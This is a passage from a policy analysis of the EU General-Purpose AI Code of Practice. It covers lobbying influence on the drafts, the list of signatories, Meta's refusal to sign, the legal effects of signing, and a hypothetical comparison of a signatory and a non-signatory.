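| Publication only where necessary (third draft) | Closer alignment with the AI Act | Closer alignment with the AI Act | Coincidence |
| Testers' qualifications no longer expressly in the report (final code) | Fewer rules on qualifications | None published with the code | Coincidence |
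| Broader relief for similar models (final code) | Outside tests only where a model adds risk | None published with the code | Coincidence |
| Six-monthly updates restored (final code) | Updates only after major changes | None published with the code | Neither |
| Five random samples (final code) | None known | None published with the code | Neither |

Companies clearly influenced the code, but that doesn't mean they applied improper pressure. The chairs had asked for objections, and some were good. For example, the target for engineering hours would have rewarded slow work. The objection to an approval system also had a legal basis, since the AI Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release. Their influence on publication is more troubling, because companies argued for keeping their own information from the public and largely succeeded.

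The third draft required a separate assessment of whether a company's Framework was adequate for each new model, to be submitted within four weeks of notifying the AI Office of the model. The later lobby paper objected that the company would often have to write this before it had finished training the model, and proposed moving useful parts into the Framework and the Model Report. The final code has no separate assessment, and Measure 7.3(4) requires a description of future development in similar terms. The paper appears to have influenced these changes, but the chairs had already announced that they would simplify the process further.

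The changes against industry's wishes are strong evidence that companies did not control the text. The later lobby paper argued that recital 114 of the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, but the final code requires external testing. The paper also asked the chairs to remove harmful manipulation from the risks that every company must examine, but they kept it. In July, the German industry association Bitkom (2025) found the final code simpler and closer to the law than the first drafts, but still too vague and bureaucratic.

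Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, nevertheless concluded that providers had "obtained important concessions". In the same statement, quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, he credited members of parliament with securing provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He does not say in the quoted passage which concessions he meant, so it supports the claim that providers had influence but not that they caused any particular change in the table.

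Civil society also got only some of what it asked for. CAIDP, a nonprofit that works on AI and digital policy, called for independent oversight, risk assessments before the release of every general-purpose model, and explicit recognition of large-scale violations of fundamental rights as a systemic risk. Compulsory outside testing partly met the first demand, but only for models with systemic risk. On fundamental rights, the second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks every signatory had to examine, but the third draft removed it. The chairs said that other laws, or other parts of the AI Act, dealt better with some of the risks they had removed.

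The public evidence is also biased. The chairs' notes mostly explain changes to a published draft, so they provide little evidence of demands that stopped a proposal before publication. Answers to the AI Office's survey on the first draft were confidential, so it is impossible to count the companies and civil society groups that supported each change. The survey also limited each answer on risk assessment to 500 characters, compared with 2,000 on transparency and copyright, although respondents could upload longer documents.

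The most important gap in the public record runs from 30 March 2025, when feedback on the third draft closed, to the publication of the final code 102 days later. In that period, the chairs added the five samples, restored the six-month updates, widened the relief for similar models and cut the public summary. Some US companies reportedly saw a version before everyone else. If the Commission released that version, outsiders could check which of these changes came after the companies had read it.

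## Which companies signed, which declined and what signing changes

A company has to send the AI Office a Model Report only if it has signed the Safety and Security chapter and has a model with systemic risk. Few companies meet both conditions. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the code, plus xAI, which signed only this chapter. Most of these companies are not known to have a model with systemic risk.

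### Who is on the list

The Commission does not mark which signatories have models with systemic risk. Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires it to publish a list of these models, but its page on signatories does not mention one. The table therefore relies on public clues.

| Signatory | Model with systemic risk? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | The code's drafters named a model from each among the most advanced on the EU market in 2025 |
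| xAI | Almost certainly | It signed only the chapter written for providers of such models |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | Probably | They develop large general-purpose models of their own |
| AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer | No clear public sign | Many are small or specialised, but a company need not disclose how much computing power it used |

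About seven of the 22 companies therefore seem likely to have to submit Model Reports. The drafters had expected five to 15 providers, including any that did not sign, to have systemic-risk duties.

If a company without a systemic-risk model signs the Safety and Security chapter, the European Commission expects the company to specify which of its models it will apply the measures to.

### The signing in 2025 and the changes since

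The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began (Kroet, 2025). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The Commission also confirmed the code that day as an official way to show compliance (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

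Some companies signed with misgivings. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned that the EU's rules risked "slowing down Europe’s development and deployment of AI", according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). xAI accused the code of overreach, TechInformed reported, and did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters. It must therefore show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on those subjects, but it still owes Model Reports on the same terms as OpenAI.

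No major developer appears to have joined, left or changed its position in 2026, though some smaller organisations have. A copy of the European Commission's signatory page saved in April 2026 listed 28 companies as well as xAI, including two that had joined since August 2025: Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and LINAGORA, a French software company. By 1 August 2026, eight small organisations had disappeared from the list and AI Studio Delta had joined it.

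The Commission gives no reason for the eight departures. Some companies may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time. Others may have turned out not to provide a general-purpose model.

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also objected that some of the code's measures went far beyond the AI Act. Chatham House quotes him as warning that this "over-reach will throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

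Meta was still the notable exception among leading Western developers in not signing the General-Purpose AI Code when the Commission's enforcement powers began (Bertuzzi, 2026). It did sign the separate 2026 code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which the European Commission (2026) also describes as a way to show compliance with the Act. Meta therefore seems to object to the contents of the General-Purpose AI Code rather than to codes of practice in general.

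Meta's latest claims about its models make it harder to argue that the rules on systemic risk do not apply to it. In October 2026, it released Muse Wonder, which it claimed matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Meta published no benchmarks to support this, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. If the claim is true, Muse Wonder probably has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Meta would then have the duties in Article 55 if it placed the model on the EU market.

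Constantin also writes that Meta's duties depend on whether it publishes the model's weights, which is true only of less advanced models. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some documentation duties, but the European Commission excludes models with systemic risk from this exemption, as Constantin noted in an earlier article, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

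### Chinese developers and newer companies

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and all other Chinese developers are missing from the list. In spring 2026, the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* called Meta and the Chinese developers notable gaps, but found that most providers of the most advanced models on the EU market had signed.

The Chinese companies do not appear to have publicly explained why they did not sign. They may see little advantage in signing, or may not think their models pose systemic risks under the Act. The Act still applies to them if they offer a model in the EU, which can include releasing it as a free download.

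Younger American companies such as Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, have not signed either. A company that has not yet released an advanced model in the EU loses little by waiting, because the code has no deadline for signing.

### What signing changes in law

Signing mainly changes how the AI Office checks a company and how the Commission may treat it after a breach. A signatory can still be in breach of the Act.

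For signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on monitoring whether they follow the code (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025). The AI Office can check a signatory's Model Report against the code's specific commitments. For example, if the report contains three random samples from a test, the Office can point out that Measure 7.3 requires five.

A fine would normally depend on a breach of the Act itself, such as inadequate evaluation under Article 55, and breaking a commitment in the code is not automatically such a breach. But a signatory that failed to deliver a Model Report would lose its simplest way to show compliance and would have to explain how else it had met its duties.

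Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. It does not require a reduction or specify how much weight the commitments should carry. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that signatories were expected to face smaller fines and less scrutiny. A company that signed and then ignored its commitments would have a weak case for either.

The European Commission also promised signatories a year of leniency. Until 2 August 2026, it would treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* warned that this could create a two-tier system, because companies that had not signed lacked this protection.

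The difference mattered less at the time because the Commission could not yet fine anyone. It may matter more in later disputes about that period. For example, if the Commission now examined how a company had assessed a model in early 2026, a signatory could rely on the promise, but Meta could not.

A company that signs now may not get similar leniency. In its advice on signing, the European Commission still mentions good faith towards new signatories and gives no end date, but its more specific advice is that it enforces all the duties in full from 2 August 2026.

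Signatories can also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version.

### What a company that has not signed still owes

Providers that have not signed the code have the same four duties under Article 55 as signatories, and the same two-week deadline for notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk.

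A company that declines to sign the code must show that it complies with the Act by "alternative adequate means", and the European Commission judges whether they are adequate. The Commission requires the company to report the measures it has taken and expects it to explain how they meet the Act, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code.

The Act does not require these companies to write a Model Report, but it requires them to document some of the same information. Annex XI, Section 2 requires a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria and metrics. Where applicable, the description must also cover adversarial testing and changes made to the model through alignment and fine-tuning. The companies must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request.

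A company that has not signed the chapter does not have to send random samples without a request, calculate a safety margin or update a report every six months. The Act does not expressly require outside evaluators either. In a careful gap analysis, the company would still have to explain what it did instead. For instance, if its own staff ran every test, it should show why their results are reliable.

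The European Commission knows less about how companies that did not sign the code comply with the AI Act, so it may send them more requests for information and for access to test their models. It will typically need more detail from them, including about changes to a model after release. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company could therefore refuse to do a gap analysis, but it would still have to prove in some other way that it complies.

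### Two companies with the same model

Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each develop the model from the worked timeline. Alder has signed the code and Birch has not.

| Event | Alder, signed | Birch, not signed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of training compute, 4 January 2027 | Notify the Commission by 18 January | The same |
| Preparation for release | Confirm a Framework by 15 February and give the AI Office access by 22 February | Assess and reduce systemic risks, but no Framework with a fixed deadline |
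| Outside testing before release | Required for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Not expressly required |
| Launch, 1 June | Model Report that day, or an interim report at once and the full one by 22 June | Documentation ready for a request; a report on compliance measures, with no fixed date in the Commission's advice |
| New tools, 1 September | Updated report complete before the tools go live, and delivered within five business days of its confirmation | Updated assessment and documentation, which the AI Office may request |
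| Near miss at a hospital, 4 October | Updated report within a reasonable time if the near miss materially undermines the justification | No fixed duty to report a near miss, but a continuing duty to assess and reduce the risk |
| Next six-month date | Updated report, unless an exception applies | No routine report |

If one of the models later caused a serious incident, both companies would have to report it without undue delay. Alder would also have to meet the code's deadlines of two to 15 days. Birch would have no fixed deadline, so it would have more freedom but be less sure when a report would be late.

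The AI Office learns about the two models in different ways. Alder's report would show it both the 31% from the developer's own test and the 44% from the outside firm. The office could then ask for more samples or for the file Alder keeps under Measure 10.1.

Birch's first account of its measures might not include either figure. If the AI Office sent Birch a formal request on launch day and gave it four weeks to reply, the answer would arrive on 29 June, a week after the latest date for Alder's full report. That delay is manageable. It would be a bigger problem if Birch had never hired an outside firm, because there would then be no 44% figure and nobody would know that 31% was too low.

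*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers that the Commission could use against either company, and the limit on fines is the same for both. Only Alder could ask the Commission to consider its commitments and how well it had kept them, since Birch would have none to cite.

Birch may risk a fine for misleading information sooner than Alder. Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and it can be read as covering only answers to formal requests. On that reading, the Commission could fine Birch for a misleading answer to its first request, but might not be able to fine Alder on the same ground for a misleading Model Report until Alder repeated the error in reply to a request.

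### Whether signing is worthwhile

Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis. The code does not define "relevant" results precisely or set a minimum safety margin, and a company that follows every measure can still breach the Act. Signing also exposes a company to disputes over whether it kept promises it did not have to make, such as searching early enough for an outside evaluator.

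Companies that don't sign still face uncertainty. Article 55 is much shorter than the code, and its phrase "adequate means" is at least as vague as "relevant" in the code. A company that hasn't signed has to guess what the Commission will accept, and the Commission itself suggests that such companies compare their measures with the code. The code is clearer for a company that wants to know in advance what to do.

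The objection that the code goes beyond the Act is stronger. Article 55 does not mention five random samples, six-monthly updates or tests by independent outsiders, so Meta can fairly say that a signatory takes on more than the Act expressly requires. The European Commission replies that the code imposes no obligations and only helps providers meet existing ones, which is correct in law because nobody has to sign. The Commission could also argue that a state-of-the-art evaluation would need some of the extra measures anyway.

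IAPP reported that the parliamentary negotiator Brando Benifei thought the concessions to providers left them with no excuse for not signing. This argument is persuasive for a company whose objections the drafters had accepted, but less so for Meta, which objected mainly to the scope of the final text.

It is unclear how much the promised lighter scrutiny will benefit signatories. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, so signing does not stop the Commission from scrutinising a company after a serious incident. Companies that did not sign may also face less extra scrutiny than the Commission's advice suggests. According to Bertuzzi, the AI Office has limited resources and competes with private companies for scarce experts. Each extra request to Meta or DeepSeek would take staff time that the Office also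 needs for reading Model Reports.

Signing mainly adds deadlines, samples and paperwork for a developer that already hires outside testers and writes long system cards, and it gives that developer a clearer standard. Signing is a greater burden for a developer that wants to keep all its testing in-house, because that developer would have to change how it works or defend an exception for each risk.

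### What Meta has published without signing

Meta has published a good deal about its evaluations since it refused to sign the Code. In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* introduced a stricter framework and a safety report on its Muse Spark model. The framework, titled *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

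Beyond the chemical and biological risks that Meta covers, the code requires every signatory to examine radiological and nuclear risks and harmful manipulation. Meta does not break the code by leaving these out, but a gap analysis for the AI Office should explain the omissions. Meta may have addressed these risks in unpublished documents.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* presents the evidence behind the launch decision and concludes that the remaining risks are acceptable for the model's use in Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta then assessed a version that coordinates several agents and reasons for longer, and the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* says it stayed within the same risk thresholds. A signatory to the Code would also have to examine such a change.

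Meta's next report, *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), is closer to a Model Report than Anthropic's September system card in one respect. It gives the risk level both before and after safeguards. Before safeguards, the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold, but its loss-of-control risk was "moderate or lower". Meta concluded that with safeguards the risk was "moderate or lower" in every area, and released the model. Anthropic's card gave no separate pre-safeguard estimate for the weapons risk examined earlier.

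These reports show that a company can publish serious evaluations without signing the code. They do not show that Meta meets Article 55, and Meta may have written them partly for other reasons, such as California's SB 53. Meta also chose what to include, and the AI Office would have to ask for random samples or for results that Meta left out. A signatory would have to send these with its report if they were relevant.

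The Future of Life Institute's comparison listed no framework documents for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have unpublished documents, or may have sent information to the AI Office in confidence.
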